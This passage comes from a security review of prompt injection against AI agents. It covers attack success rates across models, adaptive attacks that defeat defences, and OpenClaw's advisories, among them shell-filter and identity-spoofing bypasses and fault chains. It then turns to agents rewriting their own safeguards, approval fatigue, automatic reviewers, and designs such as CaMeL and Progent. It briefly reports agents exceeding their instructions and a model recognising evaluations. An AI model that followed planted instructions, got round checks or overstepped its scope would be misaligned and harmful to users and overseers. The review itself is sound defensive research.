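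The most striking result is for Opus 5 in a browser, where no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8's rate of 31.5 per cent is not a fair baseline, because it excludes safeguards, whereas The Decoder describes the Opus 5 result as protection in Anthropic's own software. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent encounters, zero successes would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

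Newer models are sometimes less resistant than older ones. OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, according to VentureBeat, so the share of successful attacks rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 in coding. GPT-6 Sol, released after Astra, has a failure rate nearly 14 times as high. Updating an agent or switching it to another model from the same company could therefore make it easier to attack.

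A model that recognises an injection test might resist better there than in ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its November models, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was under evaluation. This finding does not show that the model resists injection better in tests.

Google publishes less. VentureBeat notes that the Gemini 3 model card lists prompt injection under mitigations but gives no rate. However, *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes Google's method. Google generates attacks with automated optimisation and measures how often they extract sensitive information from many different conversations. The attacker does not know the conversation in advance, so an injection has to work whatever the user and the agent have discussed.

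### What repeated attempts add

An attacker with a low success rate on one attempt can have a high one over many. The published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025 that is now only of historical interest, show this. Narisetty and colleagues report that an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, working against the model in coding tasks, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

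If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.047, this gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The measured figure is slightly lower for ten attempts and much lower for a hundred. A scenario that had withstood several attacks was therefore more likely than average to withstand the next.

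This happens when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that half of them are immune, and that each attempt on the other half succeeds 9.4 per cent of the time. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7 per cent. After ten attempts, the attacker has succeeded in 31 per cent of all scenarios. After a hundred, the figure is 50 per cent, and it cannot rise further because only the immune scenarios are left.

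Later attempts against Opus 4.5 were less likely to succeed than the first, but repeated attempts still raised the attacker's overall chance of success from about one in twenty after one attempt to nearly two in three after a hundred. After ten attempts, 66.4 per cent of scenarios remained unbroken, and after a hundred, 37.0 per cent did, so the ninety attempts in between broke 44 per cent of the scenarios that had survived the first ten. That is equivalent to a success rate of about 0.65 per cent per attempt, roughly a seventh of the rate for the first attempt.

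Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern on a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would almost certainly have produced at least one success, but the measured figure was 78.6 per cent. Anthropic's safeguards reduced this to 57.1 per cent, a real gain but not enough to deter someone willing to try 200 times.

An average over many attempts can hide this effect. If the 0.41 per cent for Mythos 5 is such an average, 200 attempts produced an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. The attacker might have succeeded once in most scenarios, or many times in a few and never in the rest. The average would greatly understate the risk for someone whose agent regularly does one of the vulnerable tasks.

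### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in a fixed benchmark usually exist before the defence it tests, so a defence can score well without stopping an attacker who studies it and adjusts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues measured this gap by designing adaptive attacks against each of twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

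According to Narisetty and colleagues, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. The success rate was above 95 per cent against spotlighting and sandwiching, 96 per cent against MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, and above 90 per cent against the classifiers PromptGuard and Model Armor. Human attackers reached a success rate of 100 per cent.

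Other researchers had similar results with retrained models. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks on StruQ scored close to 1.00 on one benchmark and between 0.80 and 1.00 on another. The attacks scored 0.88 against SecAlign on the first benchmark and 0.46 on the second, where SecAlign still gave some protection. Both defences also made the model less useful while it was under attack.

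Google tested its own defences and those of other researchers for its 2025 white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. SecurityBrief reports that the baseline defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did less well against adaptive ones.

These results are good reason to distrust any defence tested only on a fixed set of attacks. They do not show that today's best models would fail 90 per cent of the time, because Nasr and colleagues published before Anthropic and OpenAI trained their 2026 models. Anthropic's later tests used adaptive attackers, and the results ranged from 0.41 per cent for Mythos 5 in coding to 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. However, Anthropic chose how much effort its attackers could make, and a determined outsider might try harder.

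### Whether an imperfect defence is worth having

OpenAI, which reports some of the lowest rates of successful prompt injection, said in December 2025 that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C of the National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view the same month. A developer can accept both statements and still think it worthwhile to train models to resist injected instructions.

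Narisetty and colleagues favour enforcement outside the model. They argue that model-level defences offer no guarantee, but not that they always fail. They accept these defences as one layer among several, and some do hold off non-adaptive attacks well. Concluding that model-level defences have little value would require assuming that a defence is worth having only if it stops every attack, a standard few people apply to spam filters or door locks.

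Developers can reply that lower attack success rates prevent harm even though some attacks still succeed. Someone who plants text on a public web page gets roughly one attempt at each agent that reads it. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page whose injection is as strong as those in OpenAI's test. The attacker would hijack 377 of them if they all ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and 21 if they all ran Astra. Most injections on the live web are much cruder, so the numbers would probably be lower for both models.

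Lower success rates also force attackers to make more attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts for one success, which is about 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 476 for Astra. An attacker who has to send a victim hundreds of emails is likely to attract attention, and each failed attempt gives the defender a sample to learn from.

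This argument has a weakness, because the attacker need not practise on the victim. Anyone can pay for access to the same commercial model, try injections on their own account, and send the victim only one that worked. The failed attempts take time and money but don't alert the victim. A successful injection may also work on many other users until the developer retrains the model. One limit, reflected in Google's method, is that the attacker cannot test injections with the victim's own files and conversation, so one that worked in testing may fail against the victim.

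The value of a lower rate also depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do. For a company handling millions of requests, cutting the rate by a factor of eighteen prevents many incidents. For one person whose agent can reach the key to all their savings, a single successful attack could be ruinous, and a lower average rate would not reduce that loss. This is why David C advises assuming that the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. His advice allows for using a resistant model, but the model's resistance should not be the reason for giving an agent dangerous access.

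Someone who runs a local agent may not get all the protection a system card describes. Some of the best results include safeguards the developer runs around the model. A third-party program such as OpenClaw that connects to the same model benefits from the model's training but may not get those safeguards. A small model on home hardware may have had little training against injection, and its owner would have to add any classifiers themselves.

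## The case for fixing the application, and where patching stops

Training a model to resist injection does not stop attacks that don't depend on fooling it. The application around the model is ordinary software that checks logins, opens network connections and handles files, and a bug in that code can give an attacker control of the agent. Once developers find and fix the bug, the attack fails on every updated machine, however the attacker words it. No model-level defence can guarantee this. Amazon, for example, closed the hole in Kiro's configuration file with a single release.

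Most known faults in OpenClaw are of this ordinary kind. Of the 470 security advisories researchers filed against it by mid-April 2026, only 11 concern the model's context window.

### What the 470 advisories describe

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 advisories by the part of the program at fault. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them between 31 January and 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of February, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more arrived from March to 15 April.

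| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connects the other parts and checks who may give orders | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | Receive messages from services such as Telegram and Slack | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out tool calls on files, processes and the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
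| Container boundary | Confines tools in a sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load third-party additions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | Host system, model provider, messages between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also has the most serious faults, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Nearly all of these faults would remain in the code even if the model never followed a planted instruction, so the case for patching is strong.

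However, the 2.3 per cent does not measure the share of the danger that comes from prompt injection. A model's general tendency to follow planted text is not a fault in OpenClaw's code, so no advisory covers it. Some faults in other rows also require an injection before an attacker can exploit them. Suwansathit and colleagues cite a flaw in how the browser tool handles file paths, which an attacker could exploit widely only by first misdirecting the model.

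### The same mistake in many places

Many of the 470 faults come from what the study calls a closed-world assumption. The developers wrote each component as if its input could come only from a cooperative and trusted source.

An OpenClaw owner can list the people who may message the agent. On several services, OpenClaw checked that list against the sender's display name or username, which the sender can change. On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, anyone could give the agent orders by taking the name of a permitted person. By February, researchers had reported 13 faults of this kind, on services including Telegram, Discord and iMessage.

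OpenClaw now matches only the permanent identifier that the service assigns to each account, a simple fix that the developers made mostly by deleting code. In the Telegram case, the project's own tests had confirmed that matching by username worked, so the developers also had to reverse a test. The developers of the different channels had each made the same choice separately. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 faults.

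Similarly, the sandbox code passed its settings to the container software without checking them. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, which suggests that the developers were adding a security check for the first time, whereas the Telegram fix only corrected an existing one.

### Filters that read the command and miss its effect

A local agent often works through the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Many applications filter these commands first, comparing the text of each one with a list of permitted or forbidden patterns. The filter fails when the shell interprets the text differently than the filter does.

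OpenClaw's developers patched three faults of this type between 22 and 24 February. One filter misinterpreted a line break that the shell ignores, so it missed a second command inside the first. Another treated a program that bundles many tools as a single tool, so a user who approved it once approved every tool in the bundle. A third blocked a dangerous option under its full name but allowed its abbreviation.

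All three patches work, but the filter still relies on a command's text to reveal what the command will do. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a filter that interprets commands as the shell would. Alternatively, the application could start each permitted program directly, without a shell, so the filter would not have to interpret shell syntax.

Commercial products have the same weakness. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM Research's 2025 tests of two proprietary agents. One was a coding assistant with a list of permitted commands and a list of banned options. Some permitted utilities had little-known features that could start other programs, and the testers used them to run their own code on the company's servers. Two tests are too few to establish how common this weakness is, but they show that a formal review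 process can miss it.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 52 of the reports, the problem arose partly because a filter missed a command's effect. In 77, a rule on one of the application's built-in tools did not apply to the shell, so an agent that could not read or delete a file with the built-in tool could do it with a shell command.

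Writing more rules has not solved this. Codex CLI had 120 default rules in 4,700 lines of code, and Microsoft's VS Code Copilot had 122 in 5,600 lines. People mostly report failures, so the study can't show how many harmful commands these filters stopped.

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, ran 47 hostile scenarios on OpenClaw with six models, then repeated them with a filtering layer that combined an allowlist, pattern matching, a check on each command's apparent intent and approval for risky actions. The layer stopped between one and eight more scenarios for each model. The share blocked rose from 48.9 to 65.9 per cent with GPT 5.3 Codex, the largest gain, but only from 17.0 to 19.1 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2. With Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 83.0 to 91.5 per cent.

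These results, from March 2026, support using a filter as an extra precaution, but not relying on one to protect a weak model. The layer judged each tool call separately, so an attacker could split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

### Injection has no faulty line to correct

To patch an application, developers have to find the code that behaves wrongly. When a model follows an instruction in a web page, there may be no such code, because the developers meant the application to fetch pages and run permitted tool calls. The "yahoofinance" skill didn't depend on a bug in OpenClaw either.

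Developers can still patch specific routes through which outside text gains more trust than it should. OpenClaw once recorded messages from other agents as though the user had typed them, so an attacker who misdirected one agent could give orders to another. OpenClaw now records where each of these messages came from and labels it for the model. Four of the 11 context-window advisories concern similar routes. In one, OpenClaw copied a Slack channel's description into its system prompt.

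Closing these routes leaves an attacker fewer places to plant text, but the main route has to stay open because an agent that summarises web pages has to read them. Labels marking text as external help only if the model acts on them. In February 2026, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues found in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* that OpenClaw marked outside text from only some sources, and that an attacker could imitate the markers closely enough to mislead the model.

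This argument applies to every agent that reads outside text and can act on it, however mature its code. It does not settle whether developers could change the intended behaviour so that a stranger's text no longer influences which tools the agent uses. No single patch could do that, so it would require a redesign.

### Flaws that combine

A second argument against relying on patches is that faults in different components can combine into something much worse than any one alone. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three in OpenClaw, each rated moderate or high. A tool call could choose which gateway the program connected to, and the program sent its access token to that address when it connected. Anyone with the token could then change the list of commands that ran without approval. Together, these faults meant that one tool call could lead to control of the owner's computer.

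The developers fixed all three. They limited the connection to known addresses and blocked remote changes to the approval list. Once somebody had found this chain, patching worked, because either change alone would have broken it.

The next chain of faults is hard to find. Developers usually rate and repair faults one at a time, and no single component of OpenClaw handled the whole path from the model's output to the command. The 470 advisories form about 110,000 possible pairs, too many to check by hand, though most would not combine into an attack.

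All complex software has this problem to some degree. It was severe in OpenClaw because each component had its own rules about whom to trust. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single policy check that would track who or what started each request, which could break many chains at once. This argument is partly about immature software and should weaken as the design improves, but it still applies to software that has been through a company's review process. In IBM's test of the coding assistant, hidden text in a bug report, a weak command filter and a badly isolated container together let the testers reach copies of other customers' code.

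Delayed updates are also a sign of immaturity. McCauley and colleagues counted more than 17,000 OpenClaw gateways exposed to the internet in early February. One flaw let a malicious web page run commands through an agent whose owner visited the page. The developers patched it quickly, but about a third of the exposed gateways were still running older versions. Automatic updates would help these owners more than another patch would.

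### Safeguards that the agent can rewrite

An application keeps its safeguards in files, such as a list of approved commands or a setting that turns on the sandbox. If the agent can write to those files, an attacker who misdirects the agent can switch the safeguards off.

Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. The program usually ran with the user's privileges, could access its own code and settings, and did not sandbox its main session by default. In their view, the resulting risk is intrinsic to letting an agent act as the user, so a bug fix could not remove it.

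OpenClaw builds its system prompt partly from files in the agent's own workspace. McCauley and colleagues used a web page to make the agent add instructions to one of these files, and the instructions then returned in every new session. They compare this with the established security rule that a program must not be able to modify the instructions it is executing. Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected also describe agents changing an editor's security settings, in products that let the agent write anywhere in a project.

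Developers can protect these files from within the application. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system that runs coding agents for scientists. The agents must always ask before writing to the home directory outside the user's workflow and data folders, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions.

This protection is useful against a direct edit but weaker when the agent starts another program, because the application no longer controls what that program writes. The argument therefore holds for any agent, mature or not, whose commands run with enough rights to alter its safeguards, unless the operating system prevents the agent from changing those files.

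### From separate patches to a safer design

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that developers should move from patching isolated faults to designing agents that stay within limits even when given malicious instructions. It groups the risks into prompt injection, malicious extensions, deployment vulnerabilities such as weak authentication, and harmful misoperation, in which the agent misunderstands a vague request and causes damage with no attacker involved.

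They propose four principles in response. Least privilege gives the agent only the access its current task needs. Runtime isolation separates sessions, tools and extensions, and withholds secrets by default. Extension governance means checking who published a skill and which permissions it declares. Auditability requires records of what the agent read, which authority it used and what influenced its actions, so that investigators can tell an injection from a mistake.

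Li and colleagues tested none of this and present it as a framework for later research. It is mainly useful for showing what any single fix leaves uncovered. Verifying the publisher of every skill, for example, does not protect against a hostile web page. The principles of least privilege and isolation also need enforcement outside the application, where the agent cannot switch it off.

The framework does not specify how an application should decide which actions need a person's approval. Li and colleagues call for a mechanism that adapts to risk, interrupting the user for irreversible or sensitive actions without overwhelming them. Existing approval prompts have not done this well.

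### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt can catch actions that a bug fix can't, because the user knows what they meant the agent to do. It also works with any model. OpenClaw did not ask for approval before running tools when McCauley and colleagues tested it, and they recommended adding an approval step.

The weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) studied how software professionals make these decisions. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

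Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. These figures alone do not prove that users were careless, because most prompts concern harmless commands, which an attentive person would also accept.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, during each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, but that would not easily explain why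 they caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. Many of these rules allowed a whole programming language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

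User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to build a project looks routine, but a malicious component in it could read the user's access keys during the build.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most products show only the raw command on a single line, which even a careful user may be unable to judge. IBM's testers also hid instructions in a bug report, where they were invisible on the page but present in the text the assistant read. The developer who started the assistant on that report had no way to see what they were approving.

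Showing fewer approval prompts helps only if the right ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached this conclusion with a simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. The paper assumed the strength of that effect, and changing the assumption changed how the policies ranked. The general point is still sound, because a prompt cannot protect against a consequence it doesn't mention.

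### Automatic review

Several coding agents now let a model answer most of these prompts. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the project go ahead without review. Other actions go to a fast classifier that errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. If the slower one blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the application asks the user.

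The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate check scans tool results for injections and warns the agent about them.

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6 per cent. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 89.6 per cent. For obvious dangers, a tired human reviewer adds very little to the classifier.

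The classifier did worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, it missed 17 per cent. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of auto mode's effect because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The effect of automatic review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose attack success rate was 19.03 per cent with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 69 per cent.

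The attacks in that test were designed against an older Claude model, so they were not adaptive attacks on auto mode. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying in the summer that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August Johann Rehberger published an injection that was not part of the commissioned test and that beat auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

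Automatic reviewers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on ordinary maintenance tasks with incomplete instructions. A user might ask the agent to delete old test files without saying that colleagues' files should stay. The reviewers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex. The samples were small, with only 24 such actions in Claude Code. Yang and colleagues report that an April study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), had already found that Claude Code's auto mode approved most out-of-scope actions.

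The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. When the researchers added the rules to the request and repeated the decisions, the share of these actions that the reviewers wrongly approved fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. A user can therefore gain a lot by stating what the agent may change, although few would write rules as complete as these, which came from the benchmark's answer key.

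Hiding tool results from the reviewer can also remove information it needs. A call to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier result. Even with the rules stated, reviewers in the study missed 60 per cent of the out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see those results, compared with 4 per cent when they could. But the results could also contain an injection aimed at the reviewer, a risk that Yang and colleagues did not test.

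At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The product comparison by Zhong and colleagues lists Claude Code's sandbox as optional. If it still is, a user who keeps the default settings gets the automatic reviewer without the isolation.

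## The case for redesigning the application around untrusted text

Approval prompts and automatic reviews come just before the agent acts, when untrusted text may already have influenced the action. Some researchers propose instead designing the application so that untrusted text cannot authorise a consequential action, however it affects the model.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with today's kind of language model, so they ask developers to give up some flexibility in return for a guarantee.

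The guarantee would not depend on how an attacker words the text. If the invoice contains a planted note saying that the accountant's address has changed, a well-trained model might find the note suspicious, but a redesigned application only has to record that the address came from an invoice, not from the user or the user's contacts, and refuse to send anything there without asking the user. This weakens the argument that stopping such an attack requires knowing what the user meant.

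### Security rules from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues trace these designs to three old ideas. One is the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. It checks every access against a policy, and it must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to verify. Many current agents fail the first two requirements, because they can get round a rule through the shell or rewrite their own safeguards.

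The principle of least privilege comes from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Under it, an agent summarising a web page should not be able to send email.

Kenneth Biba's 1977 model concerns integrity, or how far a system can trust a piece of information. It has two rules. A program that reads information below its own integrity level drops to that level, and a program cannot write to anything above its level. An agent that reads a stranger's web page therefore drops to low integrity under the first rule, and the second rule then prevents it from sending money or changing protected files. The agent can regain its higher level only through an endorsement from a trusted source, such as the user approving a particular payment.

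Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. Integrity labels can mark data as trusted or untrusted, and an agent's context counts as trusted only if every item in it is trusted. Confidentiality labels can list who may read the data. Under the rule in *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), if users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both. *SPA* (2026) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps both kinds of label for the agent's whole context and checks them before each tool call.

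If developers applied Biba's rule to a whole agent, then once the agent had read one web page, it would need the user's approval for every consequential action for the rest of the session. Developers can avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes work between them.

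Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. When the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2, the controller shows the summary to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names. It may receive the quarantined model's actual output only if the controller can check that the output is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

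Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

Google DeepMind researchers later found another flaw. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without having read the injection.

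### One email task in CaMeL

DeepMind proposed CaMeL in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using an example request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model receives only the request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the address, and sends the reminder.
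2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the email. The policy always allows this step. The interpreter marks the email as untrusted, because someone else wrote it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy, which allows email only to trusted recipients. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the application can ask the user.

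An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox would fail even if the quarantined model followed it, because that model has no tools and the program has no step that forwards anything. If the injection substituted the attacker's address, the interpreter would stop at step 4, and the attack would succeed only if the user approved the unfamiliar recipient. An injection could still send the reminder to the wrong trusted contact, because the policy would allow it.

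CaMeL attaches marks called capabilities to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. The design also benefits local agents because the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company hosting the privileged model receives the request but not the user's email. A small model is easier to fool, but the design already assumes that an attacker may control the quarantined model.

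Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's 2025 model o3, completed 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so a user would pay much more for each task.

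### Checking each tool call with Progent

To use CaMeL, developers have to replace the agent loop. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loop and checks the model's tool calls against a set of rules before they run. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as who may receive a message. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. Because the model reads untrusted text when it revises the rules, an attacker could try to make it grant a new permission. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a conventional program that answers logical questions. The new rules take effect automatically only if they allow no tool call that the old rules blocked. Otherwise, they need approval.

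In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages, and the user approves. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

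With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent while the agent remained about as useful. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. These runs simulated a careless user who approved every new permission. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. Rules written from the user's request alone, and never revised, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5 per cent, so they provided most of the protection on that benchmark.

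Progent can also run as a proxy, without any change to the agent's code, but then it cannot check calls to the agent's built-in tools because those calls bypass the proxy. This is a serious gap for local agents that have their own file and shell tools.

### Agents with narrower jobs

Developers can get some of the same protection from simpler designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and code-then-execute, of which CaMeL is an example.

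| Pattern | Limit on the agent | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about its own document |
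| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only by name | Distort the value behind the name |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before anything reads outside text | Distort the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the removal |

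One of their case studies is an assistant that searches and organises the files on a computer. The user asks it to move every tax-related PDF into one folder. If the assistant has full use of the shell, any file it reads might make it run harmful code. A fixed plan to search for files and move them is safer, but injected text could still point those operations at private files. The map-reduce version gives each file to a separate model that can only answer yes or no, and the assistant moves the files marked yes without reading them. A malicious file can then affect only whether it gets moved itself. This works well for sorting files, but not for tasks that the assistant can't divide this way.

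Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for choosing what to remove. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should run under human supervision or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers deletions and payments, because they change things.

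An email assistant could follow the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders, working without access to real private data, or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option can still fail, since a trusted sender can unknowingly forward a hostile message. Many local agents start with access to untrusted text, private data and unsupervised outside communication. Their owners would have to supervise them or split the work, for example by letting the agent browse the web first and cutting off its outside communication before it opens private files.

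### Results on harder tests

Narisetty and colleagues (June 2026) tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, the small open-weight model, which both ran the agent and wrote the policies. The attack success rate fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. They then wrote an adaptive attack to persuade the policy-writing model to allow the malicious action by presenting it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. This attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

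This result is encouraging because adaptive attacks had beaten most of the model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. But the study was small, and it came from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this kind of design. The researchers used one attack template and eight user tasks from each of three applications. They suspect that the template's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may partly reflect a weak attack. In one application no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers every average. Without that application, the three rates are about 39, 6 and 4 per cent.

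In this test, Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so a weak policy-writing model may partly explain the drop.

AgentDojo is an easy test of usefulness for these designs, because an agent can plan most of its tasks in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of its 97 tasks that require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that each include a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded against it either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. With GPT-4o,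 an agent using Progent completed 6.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for an undefended agent.

CaMeL's zero may not be entirely due to its design. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own tests on the same tasks because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each group of tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that the policies for both CaMeL and Progent on AgentDojo drew on the benchmark's full specification. AgentDyn also told agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, which poorly suits designs that turn to the user in difficult cases. Even so, people often ask a local agent to follow a guide or react to what it finds, and AgentDyn is closer to that work than AgentDojo is.

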